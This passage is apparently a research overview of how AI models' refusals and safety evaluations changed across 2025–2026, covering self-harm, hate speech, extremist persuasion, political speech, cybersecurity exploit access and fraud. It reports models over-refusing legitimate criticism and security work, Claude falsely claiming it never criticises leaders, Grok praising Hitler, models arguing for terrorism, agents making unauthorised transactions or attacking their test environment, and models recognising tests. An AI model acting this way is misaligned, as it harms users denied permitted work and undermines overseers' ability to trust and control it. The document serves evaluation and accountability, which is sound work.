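The Instant models improved less steadily on self-harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that their failure rate with simulated users fell from 15.8% for GPT-5.1 to 2.4% for GPT-5.2, then rose to 7.6% for GPT-5.3 and 8.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had designed GPT-5.3 Instant to give fewer needless caveats and dead ends. That may also have made it less careful about self-harm, although OpenAI did not make this connection.

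The August 2026 card from OpenAI covers the later versions.

| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, fixed conversations | 15.4% | 15.6% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 6.6% |
| Self-harm, simulated user | 18.4% | 16.1% | 14.8% | 3.3% | 9.9% |
| Mental health, simulated user | 1.6% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Emotional reliance, simulated user | 1.3% | 3.5% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 3.9% |

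GPT-5.3 Instant's failure rate with simulated users was 7.6% in the May card and 18.4% in the August table, so OpenAI must have made the self-harm test harder or graded it more strictly. Within the August table, the June update cut failures by more than three-quarters, but Sol then lost much of that gain. OpenAI calls this regression statistically significant, and it is the clearest recent sign of loosening in this category. It barely appeared in the fixed conversations, where Sol's failure rate rose by only 0.3 points.

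For users under 18, for whom the rules are stricter, Sol failed 1.3% of the self-harm conversations, compared with 2.3% for the June update. On eating disorders, Sol failed 19.2%, compared with 36.5% for the June update. OpenAI found no statistically significant differences in these scores, which suggests that the eating disorder test is small.

### Why live use may not show the problem

OpenAI released both GPT-5.3 Instant and the August version of Sol despite their worse self-harm scores. It had run trials of each with real users and had seen no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm. These trials are relevant evidence, but they can easily miss a change.

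The March card for GPT-5.4 shows why. Using an early version of the method it later used to forecast GPT-5.6 Sol's everyday behaviour, OpenAI estimated that 2.7 in 100,000 of GPT-5.4's answers would break the self-harm policy, compared with 3.6 for GPT-5.2. If a trial collected 100,000 answers from a model at GPT-5.4's level and another 100,000 from a successor that broke the policy three times as often, OpenAI would expect about three violations from the first and eight from the second. Chance alone could easily produce that gap. A trial ten times as large would be enough to tell the two models apart, but OpenAI doesn't say how large its trials were.

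An average over all conversations is also a poor measure of the risk to vulnerable users. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 50 in every 100,000 messages showed signs of suicidal thinking. If all 2.7 violations per 100,000 were answers to such messages, roughly one in 20 of those messages would get an answer that broke the policy. The estimate is crude because it combines figures from different models and months, and some violations may come in conversations where nothing seemed wrong. Still, it suggests that the risk to a suicidal user is closer to the failure rates on hard conversations than to the averages over all conversations.

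For the July models, OpenAI forecast that disallowed mental health answers would fall by roughly 40%, from 0.03% of turns with GPT-5.5 to 0.02% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Those rates are about ten times the March estimate of 0.0027% for GPT-5.4, but OpenAI had substantially changed its method since then, so the difference is not evidence that the models became ten times worse. On the fixed self-harm conversations, the three GPT-5.6 models failed 3.8% to 5.5% of the time. GPT-5.5 failed 8.3% of the time, double its April rate.

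### GPT-6 Astra and unspoken risk

On self-harm, GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol by the new safe completion rate. OpenAI also tested Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which, typically, no single message reveals the danger. For example, a user might mention giving away a pet and much later ask how long a neighbour is usually away. The model has to connect the signs and respond before the user states an intention. Astra improved significantly on all of these tests. OpenAI also ran them with an extra safeguard called safety context, which gathers warning signs from a user's separate conversations. A model that sees only the current chat would miss signs from earlier ones.

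These tests are closer than the earlier ones to how a crisis might unfold. They also make a new kind of error more likely, because a model that looks for hidden signs of a crisis will sometimes mistake ordinary tiredness or sadness for one.

### Outside checks and over-refusal

The clinicians' ratings are the best check on OpenAI's scores, even though OpenAI recruited the clinicians. The ratings support the claim that answers improved between GPT-4o and the October version of GPT-5, but they do not support an improvement as large as the automated tests showed. They do not cover later models.

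The evaluation group Telos takes a less favourable view of two small models, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano. Telos' *Oh baby* describes a test with 58 single prompts and eight scripted conversations, one of them based on a real case. Telos concluded that Nano's behaviour followed the same pattern as an earlier incident. This is weak evidence about the category as a whole. The 58 prompts covered 11 kinds of risk, so few can have concerned mental health, and the scripted conversations couldn't adapt to the model's replies. It is still a useful warning, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tables cover the large reasoning model, and people may use the small ones in other companies' products.

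In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz saw no improvement in the model's scores for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and pointed out that these scores measure only whether the model broke the policy. OpenAI's descriptions of what the scores measure are inconsistent. Its October blog post describes the 92% result on the mental health test as the share of answers that showed the desired behaviour, while the system card describes it as the share that contained nothing disallowed. A curt refusal followed by a helpline number might well contain nothing disallowed without showing the desired behaviour.

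None of the self-harm scores measures how often a model gives that kind of answer to someone who didn't need it, such as a bereaved parent trying to understand a death or a teacher asking about warning signs. Astra's better over-refusal result doesn't measure this either, because it combines all subjects.

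## How have models handled requests for hate speech and extremist persuasion?

Requests for hateful or extremist content vary widely. Developers generally forbid models from writing a post that abuses immigrants, for example, or helping a user talk someone into joining a terrorist group. But the best case against reparations for slavery is ordinary political argument, and a model that won't write it is over-refusing.

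Models' responses to requests for abusive content, harmful persuasion and contested political material have changed in different ways. Even small models from 2024 refuse nearly every direct request for abusive content, so later models had little room to become stricter. On harmful persuasion, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became much stricter during 2025, while Google's varied widely from one release to the next. On contested political subjects, most of the evidence points to fewer refusals. None of these trends is as well measured as the one for biology.

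### Abuse of a group

*PersonaHate* (2026) tested three models with 3,400 direct requests each for hateful text about 34 identity groups. GPT-4o mini refused 96.2% of the requests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku refused all of them. The study detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I apologize", so it would have counted a hateful answer that opened with an apology as a refusal. The true refusal rates are probably still high. Later models had little room to improve but could have become more compliant, and the three tested are too old to show whether that happened. OpenAI's own hate scores don't reliably show this either, because a grading error involving translations and the merging of two tests distort the trend.

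The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, used less blatant prompts. It held more than 25,000 chats with models from six developers between August and October 2025. *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) reports that some models wrote hateful material in response to fairly simple requests, including a YouTube script that blamed economic collapses on central banks supposedly controlled by Jews. This is compatible with the near-total refusal in the other test, because open requests for hate are easier to recognise than a request for a script about banking, which may not look hateful until the model has written it.

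Claude scored 80 out of 100 on the ADL's index, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21, according to JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem*. The ADL scored how well each model recognised and rebutted bigoted ideas, not how often it refused requests, so a model could lose marks for summarising an antisemitic document without comment, even if the user had asked only for a summary. The index also covers a single period, so it can't show whether any developer's models had improved.

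Models also sometimes refuse people who are trying to remove hate. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on rewriting offensive posts in clean language. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5%, depending on the model and the collection of posts. Mistral's Mixtral had the lowest rate on one collection (3.7%) and the highest on another (32.5%). The second collection names many more social groups, which probably made the posts look more dangerous to rewrite. A moderator who wants to soften a slur may therefore get a refusal because of the group it names.

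### Grok's public failures

xAI's chatbot Grok answers users in public on the social network X, so its failures are easier to see than those of chatbots that people use in private. In May 2025, it brought false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans into unrelated conversations, which xAI blamed on an employee's unauthorised change.

A worse failure followed on 8 July. CBS News reported that Grok praised Adolf Hitler and suggested that a woman's Jewish-sounding surname explained her supposed hatred of white children. Grok also called itself "MechaHitler". PolitiFact quotes another post in which Grok described "camps and worse" as effective.

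xAI deleted posts and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted on X. Grok appeared to stop giving public text answers that afternoon, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Turkey blocked some access to the chatbot, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission. xAI later apologised.

Musk said the episode happened because Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. That can't fully explain it, because users had only asked Grok what its earlier remark meant when it elaborated on the surname. The Decoder instead traced the episode to Musk's efforts to give Grok his own political outlook, including a plan to train it on "politically incorrect facts". It also noted that the next model, Grok 4, searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as immigration and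 abortion, a behavior xAI said it would correct. The two explanations could both be true, since a model instructed to be provocative may also be easier to manipulate.

Users' requests played a clearer part in March 2026, when X began investigating "racist and offensive" posts that Grok had written in response to prompts, according to Reuters' *X probes offensive posts by xAI's Grok chatbot, Sky News reports* (2026). The subjects included religion and groups of football fans (Business Today, 2026). Grok appears to have complied with harmful requests eight months after xAI promised to stop such posts.

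These incidents show that the block xAI announced in July 2025 was not a lasting solution. They can't establish how often Grok complied, because nobody counted the requests it refused. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, examined eight developers in autumn 2025 and found that only xAI had no policy on hate speech.

### Persuading people towards violence

The clearest evidence of change between model generations comes from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. Its researchers had noticed that models refused almost every request for help with a serious crime, but many would readily try to persuade someone else to commit one. They built the Attempt to Persuade Eval to test this willingness and introduced it in *It’s the Thought that Counts* (2025).

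Each test is a conversation between two AI models. The researchers instruct the model under test to convince a user of a statement, which can range from "cake is better than pie" to a call for terrorism. A second model plays the user, who typically begins by objecting, and the first model replies over several turns. Another model then judges whether the replies attempt to persuade. The quality of the arguments does not affect the result, because the researchers could not ethically measure whether real people would be persuaded to support terrorism.

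In the first round, published in 2025, leading models argued for conspiracy theories and controversial opinions almost every time. They complied less often on topics that nearly everyone considers harmful, but even the most cautious model tried to persuade in roughly a quarter of cases. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* describes, for example, how Gemini 2.5 Pro produced arguments for joining the terrorist group ISIS.

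*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models in February. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade on the harmful topics less than 10% of the time. They also refused 15–20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or undermine human control, which earlier models almost never refused.

Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, was more compliant than its predecessor. It complied with almost every request, including ones to promote mass murder, torture and child sexual abuse. Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied in 35% of cases, an improvement on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had almost always complied. Of the twelve models in the first round, only Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini had been more compliant than Gemini 3 Pro.

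How far Gemini regressed depends on a setting, however.

| Model and set-up | Attempts on harmful topics |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning | about 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | about 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, plainer instructions | 75% |
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 | under 10% |

When Gemini 3 Pro reasoned at length before answering, it did slightly better than its predecessor. The amount of reasoning made no such difference to GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5. The 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro is also not very reliable, because Google released several versions of that model over the year and their results fluctuated widely without a trend. Google's models seem better described as erratic on this test than as steadily more permissive.

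The test differs slightly from a direct request. The instructions described the conversation as a research study and told the model to persuade "as if your life depends on it". Gemini 3 Pro still attempted persuasion 75% of the time when both sentences were removed, so the wording explains only a little of its behaviour. The instructions also went into the system prompt, which people using an ordinary chatbot app don't control, so the result is most relevant to someone who builds their own software on the model, such as a propagandist running a network of fake accounts.

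Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro also found that it was more inclined to manipulate than earlier models, but saw no evidence that the manipulation worked better. Kowal and colleagues point out that the odds of changing a person's belief had roughly doubled on average, though the error bars were so wide that the difference could be chance. They think Gemini 3 Pro is probably more persuasive as well as more willing, but Google's data are too limited to confirm that it is more persuasive.

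FAR.AI does not appear to have published a later retest, so the evidence of improvement in GPT and Claude comes from only one model from each company. Begmuratov (2026) ran part of the test on four models with freely downloadable weights, using 100 statements that promoted conspiracy theories. The models argued for the statements 85–100% of the time, which matches the first-round results on conspiracy theories, but this test did not cover violence.

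### Justifying violence and criticising governments

Gemini 3 Pro's results were very different in a test by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. In March 2026 the Board sent ten models direct requests about leaders and institutions in ten places. Some were for a reasoned argument that violence against a leader or institution was justified, or for a comic poem endorsing such violence. Others were only for criticism, as a protest flyer or a satirical poem. The cloud services' optional content filters were off, so the refusals came from the models themselves.

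The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) classes Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey as places that actively punish criticism of the authorities, and Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US as places that don't. The table gives refusal rates for eight of the models.

| Model | Criticism, permissive places | Criticism, restrictive places | Violence, all places |
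|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% | over 97% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% | over 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% | over 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% | over 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% | 96% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% | 91% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 72% |

Gemini 3 Pro refused 96% of the Board's requests to justify or joke about political violence, but it attempted persuasion in about 90% of FAR.AI's harmful conversations at the low reasoning setting. The Board used the default settings, which may explain part of the gap, and the form of the request probably matters too. "Explain why violence against the president is justified" states the harm in a single message, while FAR.AI gave the model a role to play and an opponent to persuade.

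Gemini 3 Flash was the more cautious of Google's two models in FAR.AI's conversations but the more permissive in the Board's test, where it justified violence 46% of the time. Some of these justifications drew on theories that political philosophers teach openly, such as the right to revolution, so a justification is not always incitement. Grok 4 Fast justified violence less often (18%) but wrote violent satire more often than any other model (35%).

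The criticism results show a form of over-refusal. The Board sent every request from Australia, where such criticism is legal, yet refusals across all ten models averaged 14% for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping. Some of its refusals included the false claim that it does not criticise any political leader.

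The cause is uncertain. Gemini 3 Pro sometimes cited Thailand's law against insulting the king, but a model's account of its own refusal is not reliable evidence of why it refused. Developers may have trained their models to avoid legal trouble, or the models may have learned the pattern from their training text. Concern for protesters' safety could also explain it, though less well for satirical poems. Models refused requests about violence at nearly the same rate for permissive and restrictive places (94% and 92%), so local speech laws seem to affect only the milder requests.

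### Contested social issues

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that tracks individual models over time. Every two weeks, it asks models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, from gun policy to religion. A refusal to repeat encyclopedia text on a sensitive subject is weak evidence of whether a model would write something hateful.

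Refusal rates in 2025 were low, from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1, and GPT-5 refused less on almost all topics. Dai and colleagues take this as confirmation of OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refuses less. But 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, compared with 5.2% of GPT-5's. Excluding those refusals leaves rates of about 1.2% for GPT-4.1 (3.9% × 0.302) and 1.1% for GPT-5 (1.2% × 0.948), so most of the apparent loosening may have nothing to do with sensitive content. However, length may sometimes not have been the real reason for a refusal. GPT-4.1 cited it for a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, yet repeated more than 380 longer pages.

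The system is better at detecting sudden changes that no developer announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's soon reached 30%. The Texas legislature was passing a bill on abortion pills at the time, but the timing is weak evidence of a link.

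These percentages come from very few pages. The 20% for abortion was two pages, one on the history of abortion and one on medical abortion. Dai and colleagues therefore repeated some of the requests 100 times each with GPT-4.1. The model refused the history page every time and never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. The change is thus unlikely to be due to chance, though the test doesn't show whether OpenAI intended it.

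Tests that ask models to argue a position give better evidence that models have become more permissive. In August and September 2025, The Future of Free Speech sent 64 lawful but controversial prompts to each of eight models, on subjects such as transgender athletes and the origin of COVID-19. It found fewer refusals than in a similar exercise in 2024. Most models were more willing to set out arguments than to write a social media post promoting them. Meta also reported that refusals on debated political and social topics fell from 7% with Llama 3.3 to under 2% with Llama 4.

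Developers differ in how much they permit, though. SpeechMap, a volunteer project that asks models to write contentious speech, found that Claude Opus 4.5 fulfilled 50.7% of its requests and the newer, smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 29.0%. xAI's Grok 4.20 fulfilled 98.2% when it reasoned first and 62.6% when it didn't. Part of Claude's low score comes from the choice of AI judge, since Sonnet 4.6's score fell by about six points on the same answers when SpeechMap replaced GPT-4o with a cheaper judge from xAI. That effect is much too small to explain the gap between the companies.

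xAI has also loosened a model on purpose. Grok 4 Fast had fulfilled only about 78% of the requests, well below xAI's usual score. After SpeechMap published the result, xAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce refusals, and its scores rose to 94.1% with reasoning and 97.9% without.

Falling refusal rates can overstate how permissive models have become, because a model can fail to comply without an explicit refusal. *AI Laws and Chatbots Face a Global Free Speech Test* (The Future of Free Speech, 2025) reports that when Princeton University researchers asked models for social media posts opposing a given view, some models wrote posts supporting it 22% of the time. Dai and colleagues also found that newer models such as GPT-5 replaced or cut parts of the text they were supposed to repeat, without indicating the change. AI Watchman's refusal rates don't count these changes.

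## How has the handling of cybercrime and fraud requests changed?

Hacking and fraud are both everyday crimes that people mostly commit for money, and hacking often leads to fraud, but developers handle them differently. OpenAI tracks hacking ability under its safety framework and must add safeguards once that ability passes a threshold. Fraud has no such threshold, since most scams need only ordinary writing, which language models have been good at for years.

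By September 2026, OpenAI's public models hardly ever wrote attack code on request, while security professionals OpenAI had vetted could usually get it. OpenAI also reports that its newest models are better at refusing fraud requests, but it gives much less detail. Cybercrime has clearly gained more safeguards than fraud, but it is much harder to establish whether the models' behaviour also changed more for cybercrime.

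### What ordinary users could get

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. Criminals use exploits to break into systems, but defenders write them too, because a working demonstration (a proof of concept) shows which flaws are serious enough to fix first. A model that refuses to write exploits hinders both criminals and defenders.

OpenAI began cyber-specific safety training with GPT-5.2, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It added more safeguards in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it rated "high" for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was acting as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could fully automate an attack.

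OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as ones to steal login details (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). The intent behind many other requests is less clear. For example, someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code may want to fix the code or to attack its users. OpenAI therefore also ran classifiers to detect suspicious activity, and it warned developers and security professionals that the classifiers might interfere with their work while OpenAI adjusted them.

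When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, it would review code and write patches for ordinary users but refused to write proof-of-concept exploits, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). The software around Astra also stops unvetted users from running large automated searches for vulnerabilities or chaining several exploits into one attack.

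That software first uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about cybersecurity or biology. A second model then reasons about each one and blocks answers that OpenAI classes as high-risk. For some riskier uses, another classifier monitors the main model's internal activity as it writes. If it detects signs that a harmful answer is coming, the text pauses until a separate check clears or blocks it.

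OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a more cautious setting for accounts the company considers high-risk. Under this setting, Astra refuses most of the dual-use security requests it would normally answer. Astra also resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

### How often the models complete a request

The best figures come from OpenAI's tests of whether its safeguards hinder defensive work. OpenAI measured the share of tasks each model completed, both with ordinary access and through Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of its programme for vetted defenders.

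| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | Astra, ordinary | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a system to test its defences) | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With ordinary access, Astra completed exploit-writing tasks about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol already completed so few that Astra had almost no room to become stricter. If each model had attempted 100 tasks, Sol would have completed five and Astra two or three, a difference that could easily be chance. It would take around 400 tasks per model to make a drop of this size convincing.

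Any large tightening must have come before GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores don't cover GPT-5.3-Codex or GPT-5.4, so earlier changes are easier to trace in OpenAI's announcements than in comparable measurements.

Astra complied with slightly more requests from vetted users than its predecessor did. On red-teaming, the gap in compliance between ordinary and Blue access widened from 58 to 69.5 percentage points.

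GPT-5.6 Sol's low completion rate without Blue access must mostly reflect refusals rather than failed attempts, because the model wrote 90% of the exploits once its users had that access.

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol also distinguish system-level blocks from the model's own refusals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Blue removes the software guardrails around the model but doesn't retrain it. Of 100 exploit requests, the guardrails therefore stopped about 85 that the model would have completed.

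The model itself, more than its guardrails, limited help with more advanced requests. OpenAI tested these with prompts on tasks such as chaining exploits, getting past login checks and gaining administrator rights. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its guardrails and 2.0% without. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained further to do specialised security work and refuse less of it, completed 95.0%. Astra completed 3.5% through Blue, so even vetted users of the general model get very little help of this kind.

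### Looser access for vetted defenders

OpenAI launched a programme for defenders, Trusted Access for Cyber, as a pilot in February 2026, with identity checks for individuals and an invitation-only route to more permissive models. In April, it announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI offered the most thoroughly vetted of them GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused fewer requests and could help analyse compiled programs without their source code.

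GPT-5.5-Cyber followed. At that stage, OpenAI still blocked even verified defenders from stealing credentials, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems without permission, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*.

In August, OpenAI divided the programme into Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, and Daybreak Red, which gives access to the specialised cyber models. The newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November, and OpenAI trained it to stay within the limits a researcher sets (OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*). OpenAI has also increased the money it offers, from $10 million in credits for defensive work in February to the $1 billion it now advertises on its *Daybreak* page.

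One of OpenAI's examples shows how much the limits have changed for vetted users. A user asks for a Mac program that bypasses the computer's password store and decrypts Chrome's cookies. Some cookies keep people logged in to websites, so a thief who copied them might be able to take over the victim's accounts. An authorised tester might want the same program to show a company that its staff are vulnerable.

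GPT-5.6 Sol refused this request with and without its guardrails, and so did GPT-5.5-Cyber. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered it. The request comes close to the credential theft that OpenAI had said it would keep blocking. It is legitimate only if the computer's owner has given permission, and a model can't confirm that from a one-line prompt, so OpenAI has to rely on having vetted the user.

This makes a vetted account worth stealing. In September, OpenAI began requiring hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts, and members who don't turn on its advanced account security get only standard access to Astra. Vetting also doesn't cover everyone who benefits. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks may build the models into their security products, whose customers wouldn't have to apply to OpenAI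 themselves.

### Blocked security work

In August, OpenAI conceded that its safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work". Security researchers had complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber persistently refused requests. The model completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests, even though OpenAI had already vetted its users. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber partly in response.

Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it expected the model's safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt long-running tasks or work with no obvious connection to security.

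These admissions are credible because a company has little reason to exaggerate the faults of its main product. But they also promote the vetted programme, and they don't include the share of harmless security requests that OpenAI blocks. The customer praise that OpenAI published is promotional too, and it also lacks that figure. Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps said that fewer needless refusals helped authorised researchers keep up their momentum, which is plausible, but his statement doesn't measure the change.

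Refusing exploit work can hinder efforts to fix security flaws. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to examine V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code on web pages, and found two previously unknown flaws that an attacker could combine. OpenAI reported them to Google, which issued a fix. A model that discussed the flaws only one at a time and refused to try exploiting them would have made the danger harder to demonstrate.

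Anthropic likewise reserves Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser cybersecurity safeguards, for vetted users. Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* lists OpenAI's Daybreak alongside Anthropic's Glasswing programme and vetted access at Google.

It is much harder to tell whether Fable is stricter than Astra on security requests. OpenAI's completion rates cover only its own models, and Anthropic's August figure for diverted requests covers only biology. Fable's reputation for refusing harmless biology questions does not reliably indicate how it handles a request to test a company's firewall.

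### Requests for scams and phishing

Someone planning fraud might directly ask a model for a phishing email (a message that tricks people into giving up passwords or money), a script for a romance scam, or a text that impersonates the victim's bank. A fraudster loses less from a refusal than a would-be hacker does, because the fraudster could write a passable version alone or adapt an old one. The model mainly saves time, though it can also improve the grammar and produce many variations.

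Fraud requests can also have legitimate purposes. Companies send their staff simulated phishing emails as training, and banks send real warnings that look much like phishing. A model that refused to write any such message would frustrate many honest people. Because phishing can be the first step in a break-in, a tester could reasonably file the same prompt under cybercrime or fraud.

OpenAI's main benchmark table has no separate row for phishing, scams or impersonation. The closest row is non-violent crime, where OpenAI's quick models improved with every version up to August 2026. That row presumably includes fraud, but the trend might look similar if the models had become much better at refusing drug requests and no better at refusing scams.

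The row doesn't measure over-refusal either. A fair test would pair each scam with a legitimate message that resembles it, such as a real bank warning, and send both to models from 2025 and 2026.

### When the model can act

Developers increasingly sell models as agents, which can use tools such as email, a web browser or a payment service. An agent that complies with a fraudulent request can commit the fraud itself, rather than only writing something for a person to use, as a chatbot does.

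Suppose a user tells an agent to bill 200 former customers for work that nobody did. The agent sends 40 invoices, recognises the fraud and ends with a message that it can't help. A grader who read only that message would record a refusal, even though 40 people had received false bills. Another agent might write all 200 invoices but stop before sending any. Chatbot grading standards would count this as compliance, although the second agent did less harm than the first.

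The sequence of steps matters too. Looking up addresses, drafting a polite reminder and sending it are each harmless on their own. OpenAI makes the same point about hacking, where a user can spread acceptable steps over several sessions, accounts and tools. An agent that judges each step separately may never find one it should refuse.

OpenAI's agent tests grade the model's actions as well as its final answer. Like the Production Benchmarks, they use difficult examples from real conversations, including some in which ChatGPT can act through connected services. OpenAI reports that Astra acts more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when someone asks it to commit fraud or help plan a violent attack. The smaller GPT-6 Sol was also generally better than GPT-5.6 Sol at recognising harmful requests and avoiding harmful actions.

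This is useful evidence that Astra improved on its predecessor, though not an estimate of how often it would commit fraud in everyday use.

The baseline from earlier models is rough. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in June and early July 2025, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan* reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than expected to comply with clearly harmful requests, including some to use dark-web tools to buy nuclear materials. But the system prompt encouraged the models to comply, and the reported examples don't separate fraud from other harms, so the results can't be directly compared with Astra's.

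Agents can also do harm that nobody requested. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests, and Astra in 6.8%. The rates fell to 7.4% and 4.3% when OpenAI added its usual instructions about asking the user for confirmation. The task instructions were deliberately confusing, but the user was not trying to steal anything. These results shouldn't count towards a fraud score, because the agent made a mistake or exceeded its instructions rather than complying with a request for fraud.

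The same distinction applies to hacking. OpenAI gave agents very hard security exercises and planted a tempting shortcut that involved attacking the surrounding test system. At the highest reasoning setting and without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a similar exercise. A count of refused requests would not capture this behaviour.

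Models could behave worse in real use than in any of these tests. Anthropic warns in an account of its own simulated agent tests that a model may act differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Astra's written reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 8.83% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Astra's apparent improvement as an agent may come from recognising tests more often, though the coding tasks weren't the fraud tests, and noticing a test doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour.

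### Did cybercrime tighten more than fraud?

OpenAI's results support several comparisons between models, but not the one between the two crimes.

| Comparison | Same test and grading? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit writing with ordinary access, GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra | Yes | 5% to 2.4% completed |
| Advanced security requests from vetted users, GPT-5.5-Cyber to GPT-5.6-Cyber | Yes | 57.3% to 95.0% completed |
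| Non-violent crime, GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Yes | 6.6% to 0.3% broke policy |
| Fraud by agents, GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra | Yes | Astra acted more safely |
| Cybercrime against fraud | No | No common scale |

The cybersecurity figures count how often a model completes a task that may be legitimate, while the crime figures count how often it breaks OpenAI's rules. As with sexual content, a change of policy can move the first kind of figure sharply while the second stays flat. The first and third rows therefore don't show that fraud tightened more.

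OpenAI restricted dual-use cybersecurity work that many honest people want, then restored much of it for users who could prove who they were. Its vetted-access programmes cover cybersecurity and biology, but it has none for people with a good reason to write a fake bank email. The handling of fraud requests seems to have improved mostly because models follow an existing ban more reliably.

For ordinary users, the claim that handling of cybercrime tightened more than handling of fraud is probably true of the rules and safeguards. It is unproven for plainly criminal requests, such as asking for help to empty a stranger's bank account, because models may already have commonly refused these in both categories before 2026. The claim is wrong for vetted security researchers, because the specialised models became much more likely to help them within a single generation.

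## Did capability thresholds cause the tightening?

OpenAI set a threshold for hacking but not for fraud, which suggests an explanation for the wider pattern. Developers may have tightened their models on biological weapons and cyberattacks because the models' abilities in those fields reached a threshold, while sexual content, hate and fraud had no threshold. This explains well which Claude models refuse questions about biological weapons, but it explains much less well when other companies' models became stricter, or by how much.

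### How a safety framework works

A framework starts with a specific danger, such as a model helping a science graduate make and spread a known pathogen. The developer works out which abilities the model would need and tests for them. Testers might compare how novices do with and without the model's help. They try to draw out everything the model can do, since a refusal during the test would hide its abilities. If the model reaches a threshold set beforehand, the developer must add certain safeguards before releasing it.

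METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks published by December 2025, nine of which contain capability thresholds. Twenty companies had promised to publish a framework, so at least eight had not yet done it.

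The table paraphrases the thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks at three companies.

| Developer | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
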